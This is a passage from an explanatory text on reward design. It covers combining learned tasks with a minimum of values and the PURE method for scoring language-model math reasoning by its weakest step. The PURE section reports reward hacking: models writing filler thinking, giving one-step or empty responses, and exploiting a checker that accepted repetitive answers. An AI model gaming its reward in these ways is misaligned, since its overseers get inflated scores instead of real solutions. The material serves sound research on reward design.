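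The minimum of separately learned values gives the exact answer in one special case. Boolean task composition uses logical operations such as "and" to combine learned tasks. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch blue objects and to fetch square ones should be able to fetch a blue square without further training.

Suppose fetching any object ends the task. The reward is 10 if the object fits the description and 0 otherwise, and each step subtracts 1. A blue circle and a red square are both two steps to the left, and a blue square is five steps to the right.

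| Object | Value for "blue" | Value for "square" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Red square | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Blue square | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that stores only the best value of going left and of going right for each task chooses the wrong direction. Going left is worth 8 for "blue" because of the circle and 8 for "square" because of the red square, so its minimum is 8. Going right has a minimum of 5, so the agent goes left, where no object meets both descriptions. The agent avoids this mistake if it learns separate values for each object it could end up with, takes the minimum across tasks for each object, and picks the object with the highest minimum.

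This is exact because the penalty for the route to an object is the same in every task. The minimum of the two values is therefore the lower final reward minus that penalty, and the lower final reward is 10 only if the object meets both descriptions.

The argument requires that actions are deterministic, that all tasks share the same environment and step costs, and that the tasks differ only in the reward for the final state. If chance can send the agent to a different object, the minimum of two expected values may again differ from the expected minimum. Most reward components in the earlier examples don't meet the last condition, because side effects can build up throughout a task. The method therefore suits combinations of goals better than a trade-off between progress and harm.

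### Scoring reasoning by its weakest step

A designer can also replace the sum over time with a minimum. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. Its method, PURE, scores a chain of reasoning by its weakest step. PURE takes the minimum of one reward over the steps, whereas the highest-minimum rule takes the minimum over the reward components.

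A process reward model scores each reasoning step. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own score plus those of all later steps, so a response can gain reward by including many high-scoring steps. In one training example, three steps of general thinking came before a solution with several errors. Summing the scores gave the first three steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. Training on such examples makes the thinking more likely and the solution less likely, so the model learns to think without solving the problem.

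PURE credits the weakest step and every step before it with the lowest score. Later steps get zero. If three steps score 0.9, −0.8 and 0.5, the sum gives them credits of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.5, while the minimum gives −0.8, −0.8 and 0. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues first change each step's reward to

rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

Here rᵢ is the score of step i, and T controls how closely the result follows the minimum. As T approaches zero, only the weakest step keeps its reward, and the ordinary sum then produces the desired credits. The algorithm can do this because it scores the complete response before it calculates the credits. In the training example, with T = 1, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step's credit was the most negative.

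Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When they combined process rewards by taking the minimum, training reached about the same performance as training on checked final answers, with 30% as many steps. When they used the sum, training collapsed at the beginning. Their best model also received rewards for checked answers on a tenth of the problems. It solved 82.5% of the problems from the AMC 2023 competition and averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks.

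The collapse under the sum is strong evidence against summing process rewards without other safeguards, but the minimum didn't stop every exploit. Adding a step can never raise a response's minimum, so a model can protect its score by writing fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues observed responses with one step or none, and changed the baseline in their training signal to prevent the one-step case. Training also collapsed within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

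The minimum suits a proof, where one invalid step can make the conclusion worthless. It fits less well when a model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it, because the mistake's score still determines the credit. A designer who wants the lowest score over both steps and components can take the two minimums in either order, but the result still depends on whether they average over chance before or after taking the minimums.
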